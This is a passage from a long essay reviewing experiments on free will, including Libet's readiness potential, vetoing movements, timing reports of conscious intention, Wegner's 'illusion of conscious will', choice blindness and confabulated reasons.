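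Other evidence favours the traditional account. Recordings from different trials become more alike before people act on their own initiative, more so than before they act in response to a signal. One would expect this if the brain prepares each movement in a similar way. Schurger's model can also reproduce the pattern, but only with the extra assumption that the noise shrinks as the movement approaches.

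An intervention would be more informative than further recordings. Armstrong and colleagues discuss passing a weak alternating current through the scalp to impose a slow rhythm on the brain. If people then tended to move at a particular point in the rhythm, and the current did not affect them in some other way, this would show that slow fluctuations help to cause people to move when they do, and don't merely precede the movement.

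Current evidence doesn't show which of the three accounts is correct. Two of them fit Libet's findings without a decision at the start of the slope, and the third doesn't require one, so his recordings give little support to the first premise.

### Cancelling a movement after the slope begins

Libet proposed that a conscious veto can stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* gives the example of someone who feels an urge to hit another person and suppresses it. Reimer, in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, notes that critics objected to Libet's dualism, because he treated the veto as something immaterial that acts on the brain. One can accept that people cancel movements without accepting this dualism. *Predict or classify*, for example, attributes the veto in its model of voluntary movement to particular brain networks.

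*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested how late people can cancel a self-initiated movement. In a "duel" that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes in detail, each of ten participants played against a computer. Participants won a point if they pressed a floor button with their foot while a light was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise an approaching movement. In the later stages, the program turned the light red when it detected one.

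When the red lights came at random, participants pressed the button while the light was still green in about two-thirds of trials. Once the computer was predicting their movements, this fell to about one-third. In roughly 20 per cent of trials they pressed despite the red light, and in about 15 per cent they started to move their foot but stopped before pressing. In the remaining trials the light turned red and their leg muscles showed no sign of movement.

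In those remaining trials, participants may have cancelled a movement early, or the program may have raised a false alarm when they weren't about to move. The researchers checked this in two ways. In 40 per cent of trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active. When the light did turn red that early, participants hardly ever moved, which suggests that they had cancelled movements they would otherwise have made. The researchers also looked for a drop in certain brain rhythms, which is a sign of preparation independent of the readiness potential. They found this drop in trials without movement when the computer's predictions triggered the red light, but not when the red light came at random. Participants therefore probably did cancel a movement in at least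 some of these trials.

When the light turned red less than about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, participants could no longer avoid starting to move. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues call this threshold the point of no return. The readiness potential had begun more than a second before the movement, so participants could still stop for most of its course.

The start of the readiness potential therefore does not make a movement unavoidable, which rules out one version of the first premise. But people can change their minds about real decisions. If the woman decides on Friday to go to the gym and calls it off on Sunday, she had still decided to go. Someone who thinks that the brain decides when the readiness potential begins could say that Schultze-Kraft's participants had decided to move and changed their minds when they saw the red light. Showing that they had not yet decided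 requires other evidence, such as evidence for one of the accumulator models.

The figure of 200 milliseconds depends partly on the method, because participants needed time to see the light, recognise that it was red and stop their leg. The biologist Jerry Coyne suggests, in Why Evolution Is True's *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016), that the limit may just be their reaction time. If so, a signal that started inside the brain might still stop the movement when it was too late for a light to do so. The estimate also varies between experiments. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds. In Schultze-Kraft's data, the chance of stopping declined gradually, so there may be no single point of no return that applies to every movement.

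Coyne's main objection concerns consciousness. Participants stopped because a light turned red, whereas Libet meant a veto that people initiate themselves. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues do not claim to have found such a veto. By "veto" they mean only cancellation, and they compare the process to a race between an internal signal to go and an external signal to stop. The participants had also agreed beforehand not to press when the light was red. With such an if–then plan, they might have stopped without making a new decision, or even before they were aware of seeing the light. The experiment did not measure when they became aware of the light or of deciding to stop.

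To test Libet's proposal, researchers would have to study people who cancel movements without being given a signal, and find out when they become aware of deciding to cancel. Coyne thinks that if brain activity predicted the cancellation before that moment, this would refute the idea of a conscious veto. That result would refute Libet's claim that the veto has no unconscious origin, but not the idea of a conscious veto, because, as with the lit fuse, the conscious decision could still have caused the cancellation.

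## When an intention becomes conscious

The second premise of the argument from Libet's experiment is that W marks when the intention to move becomes conscious. Libet's participants worked out W by remembering where a spot on a clock had been. Nobody else can observe when a person becomes aware of an urge, so researchers can't check W directly. But they can change something that happens after the urge and see whether W changes too. They can also interrupt people before they move, instead of using the clock.

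### Reading an intention off a clock

The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt introduced this kind of clock to study how people time sounds and other outside events. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews the errors psychologists have found since. People remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which makes events seem later. Early experimenters also found that people placed events too early when the pointer moved slowly and too late when it moved fast. Long practice made people's reports later but no more precise.

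When people report the time of a sound, an experimenter can measure their error and subtract it. Libet tried to correct the reported times of urges using people's errors in timing faint pulses on the hand, but this assumes that people mistime an urge by as much as they mistime a pulse. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* notes that the speed of the clock also markedly affects the times people give for their intentions.

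It is also unclear which moment people are reporting. Pressing a key usually takes more than 200 milliseconds, which is about the average gap between W and the movement, so two people who report when they pressed it may mean different moments. An urge that grows gradually may have no definite beginning, yet participants have to choose one position on the dial. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* suggests that they report when they reached a final decision rather than when they started to consider moving. If so, the earlier stages of the decision may have been conscious too.

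Another problem is that the spot returns to the same place every 2.56 seconds. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, assume that each report refers to the time closest to the key press. If a participant presses the key at the 1 o'clock position and reports 11 o'clock, the researchers record the intention as 427 milliseconds before the press. If the participant reports 3 o'clock, they record it as 427 milliseconds after. An intention noticed 1.4 seconds before the press would therefore be recorded as 1.16 seconds after it. The method cannot correctly record any awareness more than 1.28 seconds before the press.

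Asking people to time their decisions may change the brain activity that researchers compare with W. In *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* (2026), Kong, Barlerin and colleagues showed 25 participants a clock in virtual reality. The early part of the readiness potential was larger when participants had to attend to the time of their decision. Libet's instructions may therefore have strengthened the early signal whose onset he compared with W.

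### Events after the movement

Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, asked participants to press a button whenever they wanted and then report when they had decided to press it. A beep sounded between 5 and 60 milliseconds after the press, to make the press seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later participants said they had decided. At every delay except 5 milliseconds, participants reported deciding after their muscles had started to respond.

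In a second experiment, participants watched their hand on video. When the researchers delayed the video by 120 milliseconds, participants reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than they did without the delay. Banks and Isham conclude that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted, and that perceiving an earlier event in the brain could have only a small influence on the time they report.

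The video experiment supports a weaker conclusion. If participants had relied only on the sight of their hand, the delay should have shifted their answers by the full 120 milliseconds, but the shift was only 37 per cent of that. The rest of the estimate could depend on feeling the hand move or on remembering the decision. When people have two uncertain clues to the time of an event, they tend to settle on a time between the two. A beep could therefore shift the reported time of a decision even if the person remembers making it before she moved.

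Magnetic stimulation of the brain can also shift W when applied after the movement. Lau and colleagues (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, stimulated the presupplementary motor area, a region towards the front of the brain involved in preparing movements. Participants then judged their intention to have occurred earlier and their movement later. The effect was about the same size whether the stimulation came immediately after the movement or 200 milliseconds later. Control studies suggested that the effect depended on which part of the brain the researchers stimulated and would not occur if they waited too long.

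These results suggest that people judge W, the time of their intention, using some information specific to it as well as events after the movement. If they simply subtracted a fixed amount from the time of the movement, W would have shifted later along with the movement, but it shifted earlier.

*Free Will and Neuroscience* infers from experiments like these that people partly reconstruct their intentions after acting. But the experimenters changed only the time people reported for an intention, and someone can misremember when a friend called without having invented the call. The experiments are good evidence that W can be wrong by tens of milliseconds, but they don't show that participants had no conscious intention before they moved.

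### Asking people before they move

Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008), in *The timing of the conscious intention to move*, studied when people become aware of intending to move without asking them to report a time. Participants moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random. If they were already intending to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise, they had to ignore the tone.

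If participants ignored every tone, tones would be equally common at every moment before a movement. But when someone hears a tone while already intending to move, no movement follows. This leaves a gap in the timing of the tones that do precede movements. The gap starts at the earliest time at which people can tell that they intend to move, and it ends at the point of no return. Matsuhashi and Hallett put the start at 1,420 milliseconds before the movement on average, far earlier than Libet's W.

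They explain the difference with two thresholds. When preparation for a movement passes a low threshold, people can report an intention if something draws their attention to it. They notice the intention without prompting only later, when preparation passes a higher threshold. Hallett writes that the timing "may depend on how we interrogate our brain". Suppose the woman is on the phone on Monday morning, and a few moments before she picks up her bag, her sister asks, "Are you about to leave?" She may truthfully answer yes, although she would not have noticed her intention for another second if nobody had asked.

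Gavenas and colleagues point out that this method assumes people can check instantly whether they intend to move. If checking takes 300 milliseconds, someone can hear a tone before she intends to move, form the intention while checking, and then cancel the movement. The estimate would then be 300 milliseconds too early. The method also assumes that checking doesn't disturb the process that leads to the movement, which is hard to guarantee when people have to stop and examine their own state of mind.

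### Two experiments with conflicting results

Other researchers have used interruptions to test whether the readiness potential is related to awareness. In some earlier experiments, the potential was stronger when people said they had been preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that these experiments included movements that people could no longer stop. Such movements have a strong readiness potential regardless of what the person is aware of.

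The researchers recruited 24 students and kept 20 for the main analysis, because the other four had no visible readiness potential. The students waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar when they felt like it. If they heard a tone, they had to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded. After 24 per cent of the tones, they still pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds, and the researchers treated these movements as unstoppable and analysed them separately. Students answered yes after 27 per cent of the tones and no after 40 per cent, and were unsure after the remaining 9 per cent.

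In the quarter-second before the tone, the readiness potential was no stronger when students said yes than when they said no. The data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A clear readiness potential did appear before unstoppable presses. When the researchers counted those presses as "yes" trials, the readiness potential looked stronger before "yes" than before "no", which may explain the earlier findings.

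Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, used a more natural task and got a different result. Across two experiments, 51 skilled typists did one-minute rounds in which they typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Between words, a beep sometimes sounded and a question appeared asking whether they were about to type their next word. If they answered yes, they typed the word they had in mind.

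The beep interrupted the typing, so the researchers had to estimate from each person's usual pace when the next word would have begun. People were more likely to say yes when that moment was closer. The chance of a yes reached 50 per cent at 1,081 milliseconds before the estimated start in the first experiment and at 1,295 in the second. The researchers also recorded brain activity from 26 participants in the second experiment. During the one second before the beep, a signal resembling the readiness potential was stronger when participants said yes.

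| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Pressing the space bar | Typing a word from a category |
| **Question** | Were you preparing to move? | Were you about to type your next word? |
| **People in the main brain analysis** | 20 | 26 |
| **Unstoppable movements** | Analysed separately if within 200 milliseconds | Excluded if the answer was unusable |
| **Signal before "yes"** | No stronger than before "no" | Stronger than before "no" |

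The questions may have been about different things. A typist who has thought of "giraffe" can say that she is about to type it before she has begun to prepare the movement, whereas a student who is only pressing a bar has no word to think of and has to judge whether she has started to prepare. The stronger signal in the typing task may therefore come partly from finding a word. It was further forward on the head than the usual readiness potential, which fits this explanation, although scalp electrodes locate activity poorly. Huang and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether someone was searching for a word or preparing to type it when the beep sounded.

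The timing of the beeps could also explain the difference between the two experiments. On average, the beeps that got a yes came about 1.1 seconds before the estimated start of the next word, and those that got a no came about 1.4 seconds before. The readiness potential grows as a movement approaches, so it should be stronger before the "yes" answers even if it is unrelated to awareness. When Huang and colleagues simulated beeps at these times, the difference in timing alone produced a difference in the signal.

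Some unstoppable movements may have remained among the "yes" answers too. Huang and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of the answers in the second experiment because participants had typed something other than yes or no, often apparently the next word. But they did not tell participants to stop all movement at the beep, so some people may have started the next word in their heads or with their fingers and still answered the question. Beeps also came only about 0.6 seconds after the previous word on average, so the one second of brain activity before the beep often included the end of that word, although further analyses suggested that this did not produce the result.

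In the typing data, the readiness potential was larger before beeps than before uninterrupted words. This remains puzzling because beeps fall at varying times before the next word, so averaging the activity before them should blur the signal and make it smaller. Huang and colleagues suggest that beeps were more likely to fall in long pauses, which tend to have larger readiness potentials.

The figure of more than one second is also uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval in the first experiment runs from 395 to 1,766 milliseconds. When the researchers used simulations to correct for bias in their method, the estimates rose to 1,881 and 1,791 milliseconds. A correction of half a second or more shows how much the result depends on the model, and the result can't be checked against a real movement because the beep prevented one.

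Gavenas and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a very small difference in the readiness potential, because each student gave only about 20 "yes" answers. The researchers also tried to explain how students could answer the question at all if the signal before the tone was the same for both answers. Of the main models they tested, only one fitted. In that model, activity follows Schurger's accumulator model, and people judge whether they were preparing by whether the running total rises in the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If this model is right, a student's "yes" would depend partly on what happened after the tone and would not accurately describe her state when she heard it.

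However, this model does better than the other models only if people base their answers on the activity behind the readiness potential. If the answers are unrelated to that activity, every model predicts no difference. Students may have relied on another sign of preparation, such as a weakening of certain brain rhythms over the motor cortex. These rhythms were weaker before "yes" answers on one statistical test, but a second analysis did not clearly support a difference.

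The experiment by Gavenas and colleagues is the better test of whether the early readiness potential reflects awareness of preparing to move, because they dealt more carefully with movements that participants could not stop. Their result makes it unlikely that the potential begins when a person becomes aware of intending to move. The typing experiment is better evidence that people can often say what they are about to do.

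### Separating the intention from the movement

An intention and the movement that carries it out usually come so close together that it is hard to tell which one a brain signal belongs to. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, separated them in a 27-year-old man whose spinal cord injury had left him unable to move his hands. He had 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. A computer program detected when he intended to close his hand, and electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles then closed it.

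The researchers could switch off the stimulation, so that his hand stayed still when he intended to close it. They could also stimulate the muscles when he had no such intention. He watched a clock like Libet's and reported when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved, or when he had heard a tone that followed the movement.

When he intended to move but his hand stayed still, the average firing of the neurons rose 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention. The researchers tested the precision of this timing by shifting his reports at random and repeating the analysis. The rise in firing remained clear with shifts of up to about 120 milliseconds, so a 14-millisecond gap is too small to establish that the intention came first. At most, the result shows that the reported intention and the average rise in firing were close together in time.

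Average firing is only one way to measure when the brain becomes involved, and other signals in the same part of the brain came earlier. When the researchers fitted curves to individual neurons on individual trials, firing increased on average 108 milliseconds before the reported intention. The output of the program that detected the participant's intentions differed between intended and unintended movements from 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved, whereas he placed his intention about 600 milliseconds before. The motor cortex seems to have carried some information about the coming movement well before the intention he reported.

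The time he reported for his intention also depended on whether his hand moved. When it did, he placed the intention 597 milliseconds before the movement, and when it did not, 796 milliseconds before the movement would have happened. This fits Banks and Isham's finding that later events shift the reported time of an intention towards them. But he reported intentions even when his hand did not move, which is a further reason to doubt that people only infer their intentions from what they do.

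The times are hard to interpret because he judged that movements and tones happened about half a second earlier than they did. If he made the same error with his intentions, he became aware of them nearly half a second after the average firing rose, rather than at about the same time. Nobody knows whether he did, because nobody can time the intention independently.

Noel and colleagues stress that they studied a single person. He had used the implant for more than five years, and his injury and training may have changed how his brain controls movement and how he experiences it. He may have learned to produce whatever brain activity made the program close his hand. Doctors had also placed the electrodes for medical reasons, so the researchers could not record the areas where the intention may have begun. Repeating the experiment in other people would help show which results are peculiar to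 him.

### Why earlier awareness would not prove causation

None of these methods shows exactly when an intention becomes conscious. W is an estimate people make after they move, and it depends on the clock, the instructions and what happens after the movement. Studies that interrupt people suggest that they can sometimes report an intention a second or more before acting, but those estimates depend on how people understand the question and how long they take to answer. The second premise of the argument is therefore poorly supported. Libet's students might have been able to report an intention before the readiness potential began if someone had asked them at the right moment.

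This would remove one reason for thinking that conscious intentions come too late, but it would not show that they cause movements. Shum and colleagues describe a version of the accumulator model in which a person becomes aware of an intention when the running total reaches one threshold, and moves when it reaches a higher one. Awareness then always comes before the movement, but it might not affect the movement, just as a barometer reading doesn't affect the rain that follows it.

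Alternatively, becoming aware of the intention could push the total up faster, or help the person to stop. Both versions of the model could predict the same W. Researchers could tell them apart only by intervening on awareness before the movement. Lau and colleagues intervened after the movement, too late to affect it.

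## Mistakes about what we willed and why we acted

People can be wrong about more than the timing of their intentions. They sometimes feel responsible for a movement that somebody else made, or fail to notice that they are making one themselves. They also explain their choices with reasons that can't have been the real ones. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the first two kinds of mistake to argue that conscious will is an illusion.

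### Wegner's theory and the shared mouse

Wegner and Thalia Wheatley set out the theory in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). They argue that people infer that their thoughts cause their actions, rather than perceiving it, much as they infer that one billiard ball has set another moving. People feel that they willed an act if a thought came just before it (priority) and matched it (consistency), and the act had no other obvious cause (exclusivity). Suppose you look at a tree on a windless day, think that a certain branch is about to move, and see it move. If this happened twice, you might start to feel that you were moving the branch. You wouldn't if the branch moved before you thought of it, or if you saw a lumberjack shaking the tree.

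Wegner and Wheatley estimate that the thought must come no more than 3 to 30 seconds before the act, roughly as long as a thought stays in mind. On their theory, the woman's plan on Friday would not make leaving on Monday feel willed unless she thought of the gym again at the door.

Fifty-one students took part in an experiment on the role of priority. Each student sat opposite a confederate, who worked for the researchers but posed as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds, music was their cue to stop the cursor. They then rated each stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

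The students also heard words such as "swan" through headphones, and believed their partner was hearing different ones. On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on the object named in the student's headphones. The student heard the word 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the confederate let the student decide where to stop.

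Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reports that students gave an average rating of 44 when they had heard the word 30 seconds before a forced stop, and 60 when they had heard it 5 seconds before. Ratings were also higher when the word came 1 second before the stop than when it came 1 second after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people can experience willing an action that their thoughts cannot have caused.

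The evidence for this is fairly weak. The confederate often failed to force the stop, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave a usable rating at each time, and only eight gave all four. The effect of timing was narrowly significant (p was about .03). Students may also have helped to make the forced stops. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing a word drew students towards the object when they were free to stop anywhere, and found no significant effect. But a student who is thinking of a swan and feels the board drifting towards one might go along with the movement. The free trials could not test for this, because the confederate was not forcing a stop.

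Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, objects that the ratings rose only from about 45 to about 60, so the students never clearly felt that they had made the stop. Their ratings of the free stops support this objection, averaging only 56 even though the students had made those stops without the confederate's help. They seem to have been unsure who was responsible, which is reasonable when two people are holding the same board.

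In 2004, Wegner and two colleagues tested the idea with a different task. Participants looked in a mirror while a hidden confederate's arms appeared where their own should have been. Those who heard each movement announced beforehand rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on average, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Both ratings were below the middle of the seven-point scale. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many studies that have conceptually replicated this result, for example with moving squares on a screen and other people's eye movements. A well-timed thought therefore probably makes people feel somewhat more responsible. But a conceptual replication changes the task, so these studies don't show how reliable the result with the shared mouse is.

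Other researchers think the feeling comes mainly from the motor system. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* contrasts Wegner's theory with the comparator model, in which the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. Nahmias discusses a woman, described by Oliver Sacks, who had lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, yet she no longer had a normal feeling of agency. But a musician can feel responsible for every note without a conscious thought before each one.

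The two theories are compatible. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, calls for models that combine them, and Shepherd favours accounts in which the brain weighs several cues to judge as accurately as it can. If signals from the motor system are among those cues, the feeling of willing is usually connected to what produced the movement.

### Feeling without doing

Electrical stimulation can produce a stronger impression of willing than sharing a computer mouse does. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported stimulating the supplementary motor area in epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains. Some patients felt an urge to move a particular part of the body, or felt that it was about to move. A stronger current at the same place sometimes made that part move.

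In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported stimulating the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients reported wanting to move a hand, an arm or their lips. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although the researchers detected no muscle activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their mouths or limbs but denied having done so.

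These patients were few and had brain tumours, and they had to describe unusual experiences during an operation. But the results are hard to dismiss as uncertainty about who did what, since nobody else was moving. They also don't fit Wegner's theory well, because there was no movement for a patient to match with a thought. They show that the movement and an intention, or something that feels like one, can each occur without the other. They do not show that intentions make no difference when people act normally, because a current applied to one part of the brain may bypass the usual route from intention to movement.

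### Doing without feeling

Facilitated communication is an example of the opposite mistake. In this technique, a facilitator supports the hand of someone who cannot speak, perhaps because of autism or cerebral palsy, while that person types. People who had hardly communicated before appeared to type whole sentences. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (Mele, 2018) describes how researchers then discovered that the facilitators were choosing the keys, although many sincerely believed they were only supporting the hand.

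Wegner and Valerie Fuller reproduced the effect in the laboratory. They asked students to place their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys and sense the tiny muscle movements of a confederate whose fingers rested on theirs. The students heard easy questions, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States, and believed that the confederate heard them too. The confederate actually heard nothing, but the students still gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time and attributed 37 per cent of the influence on the answers to the confederate.

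People under hypnosis can also act without feeling that they are acting. When a hypnotist suggests that someone's arm is getting lighter and rising, the arm may rise, and the person may say that it went up by itself. Wegner and Wheatley explain this by exclusivity. They argue that after following a series of instructions, people come to see the hypnotist as the cause of what they do, and their own thoughts as echoes of what the hypnotist says.

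*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) defends a different explanation, called cold control theory. On this theory, the person raises the arm intentionally but is not aware of the intention. A rival theory holds that hypnosis weakens the brain's executive control, so that the suggestion triggers the movement directly. Lush and Dienes reply that much evidence points to goal-directed control of hypnotic responses. They also note that the best predictor of how well people respond under hypnosis is how well they respond to the same kind of suggestion without it, which makes a special trance less likely. Experienced meditators, who practise noticing their intentions, are harder to hypnotise, as cold control theory predicts, though they may differ from other people in other ways.

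If cold control theory is right, hypnosis is poor evidence that intentions don't cause behaviour. On that theory, a hypnotised person's arm rises because they intend to raise it, and their only mistake is believing that they don't intend to.

### Explaining a choice

The woman may know that she is walking to the gym and still be wrong about why. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected them.

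In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. But the students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by applying a theory about what usually leads to such choices. As evidence, they report that observers who only read a description of a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. People's explanations can still be right if their theory happens to be correct.

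Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the researchers could see these influences only by comparing many people, which no participant could do. In the stocking study, each pair would have got about 25 per cent of the choices if position had no effect. Position could have produced the actual result by changing the choices of only 21 shoppers in every 100, so most of those who denied its influence may have been right. Similarly, about half of the students who named Tide after learning the word pairs would probably have named it anyway.

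Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. If so, a shopper who said that the last pair was better made would be reporting the comparison that decided her choice. She would be wrong about the quality of the stockings and unaware that their order mattered, but not wrong about what she was trying to do.

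### Explanations for choices that people never made

Some false explanations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that a chicken's claw reached only his left hemisphere and a snowy scene reached only his right. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him to explain his choices, his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

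He did not hesitate or say that he didn't know, which suggests that people can make up a reason without noticing. But few people have had this operation, and it had cut off the speaking half of his brain from the information it needed. Someone with an intact brain would normally have seen the snow and could have mentioned it. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues also questioned how complete the separation is, having found that two patients could say where an object had appeared in either half of their vision.

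Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found similar explanations in people with intact brains. In an experiment they published in 2005, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had preferred it. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph.

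Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these switches at the time. Including the switches they later said they had suspected, they detected no more than 26 per cent. One participant explained a choice by saying "I like earrings", although the woman they had actually chosen wore none. Participants' explanations for switched photographs were about as detailed and confident as those for photographs they had really chosen. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said that they would have noticed such a switch. The researchers call the failure to notice these switches choice blindness. They later found it among supermarket customers who had chosen between two jams or two teas and noticed no more than a third of the switches.

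A participant asked why she prefers the photograph she is holding may simply describe what she likes about it. The experimenters could hardly tell explanations of switched choices from explanations of untouched ones, so a fluent and confident answer is little evidence that someone remembers her reasons. This doesn't show that the explanations of untouched choices were false. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found in 2013 that participants detected 80 per cent of the switches when an interviewer first guided them through their memory of making the choice, compared with 33 per cent without the interview. The interview may have reminded them of the face rather than of their reasons, but either way they could remember more than they normally used.

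Nobody knows how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life. Psychologists test influences that participants are unlikely to guess, rather than obvious ones such as rain making someone open an umbrella, so the error rates in these experiments are probably higher than in ordinary life. But people also make mistakes about their reasons in serious situations. In an experiment that Shepherd describes, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went to help before the recording ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that five others were nearby. Nisbett and Wilson report that participants in such experiments insisted that the presence of other people had not influenced them.

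### From some mistakes to an illusion of will

Wegner starts from people's mistakes about what they willed. People can feel that they willed an act they didn't perform, or act without feeling that they willed it, so he concludes that different processes produce the feeling and the act. If so, the feeling is not a direct perception of a thought causing an act. Wegner and Wheatley then go further and call it an error to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions at all.

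The evidence reasonably supports the first conclusion, but the last step does not follow. Nahmias compares the feeling to seeing an orange. A hologram can make you see an orange that isn't there, but oranges still cause most experiences of seeing one. Visual illusions often arise because the brain relies on cues that are normally right. For example, the cues that make two equal lines look unequal in some drawings also help people judge depth. Wegner's experiments may work in the same way, by creating an unusual situation where a person's thought matches someone else's act.

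People can be right that an intention caused a movement without feeling the brain processes that link the two, just as people who watch two billiard balls collide are right that one moved the other, though they can't see the molecules. According to Nahmias, Wegner would have to show that the brain processes behind conscious intentions don't influence the processes that produce behaviour, and he can't show this by pointing to occasional mistakes.

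In his book *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner tried to close the gap by claiming that "it has to be one way or the other". Either conscious will normally causes behaviour and the strange cases are exceptions, or unconscious processes cause all of it. Mele sees no reason to accept this choice, because different actions may have different causes, and a single action may depend on both a conscious intention and automatic processes. The facilitators, for example, did not know that they were choosing the keys, but they had sat down to help someone type, and without that intention there would have been no sentences. They were wrong only about which of their mental states guided the typing. The patient who pointed to the shovel also had a good reason, the snow, but was wrong about what it was.

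Wegner has a better reply, which is that we have no independent way to check the feeling of will, whereas anyone can check an optical illusion by measuring the lines with a ruler. If the feeling comes from an inference, it would be the same whether the thought caused the act or some unconscious process caused both. People who believe in conscious will because they can feel it working would then lose their main reason for believing in it. This fits Wegner's more careful wording in *The mind's best trick* (2003), which says only that experiences of will "might not reflect direct perceptions" of thought causing action.

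This reply succeeds against anyone who relies on the feeling alone, but it leaves the question open. Researchers can test whether distal intentions (intentions to do something later) affect behaviour without asking what anyone felt, by strengthening people's intentions or having them make plans. These experiments suggest that the feeling is often right about distal intentions. There is no comparable experiment for proximal intentions, so nobody yet knows how often the feeling is right about them.

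### How far to trust an avowal

An avowal's reliability depends on the question it answers. People are probably most reliable about what they are doing. Shepherd suggests that the experience of acting helps people notice when an action is going wrong, which requires a roughly accurate picture of what they are trying to do. If the woman tells her neighbour at the bus stop that she is going to the gym, he has good reason to believe her, because she is using the same information to choose her bus. Most of the mistakes described above required a shared mouse, a hypnotist or an electrode, and even then many participants were unsure rather than convinced.

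Her answer about next Monday is less reliable, and for a different reason. She may describe her intention accurately and then not carry it out. Her neighbour can still learn from the answer, especially if she says she has no plans to go, since people rarely exercise without intending to.

Her explanation of why she went to the gym is the least reliable, partly because "why" can mean two things. If the neighbour wants to know what she values about going, she can tell him it's the exercise, and he would need a good reason to doubt her. But if he wants to know what made her go, she has to say what she would have done if circumstances had been different, which she can't observe any more than he can. If he has noticed over the past year that she walks past the gym whenever her colleague's car is missing, he may know the answer better than she does.

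Her answer is more trustworthy if he asks soon after she decides, and if the cause of her decision was something she was thinking about at the time. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but start to guess when asked for causes they never attended to. She can probably say whether her sore knee or the rain decided it if she weighed them at the door, but she may only be able to guess if she just picked up the bag and left.

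## Whether being conscious gives an intention causal power

If the woman says that she picked up her bag because she intended to go to the gym, she could be right in more than one way. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The brain activity that realises her intention causes her hand to move. Brain activity "realises" an intention if having that activity is what having the intention amounts to at that moment.
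- Her intention moves her hand in virtue of its content, which means because it is an intention to go to the gym and not, for example, to go back to bed.
- Her being conscious of the intention makes a further difference to what she does.

Hardly anyone in this debate doubts the claim about the brain. Many philosophers have worried about whether an intention's content affects behaviour, and someone who accepts that it does can still think that consciousness adds nothing.

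### Which experiments bear on which claim

The most direct evidence about the brain comes from the experiments in which surgeons applied a current to it and the patient's body moved. These experiments show that brain activity can move the body, so the activity that realises an ordinary intention probably does too. This isn't certain, because the surgeons produced the activity with a current and the patient had not formed an intention to move.

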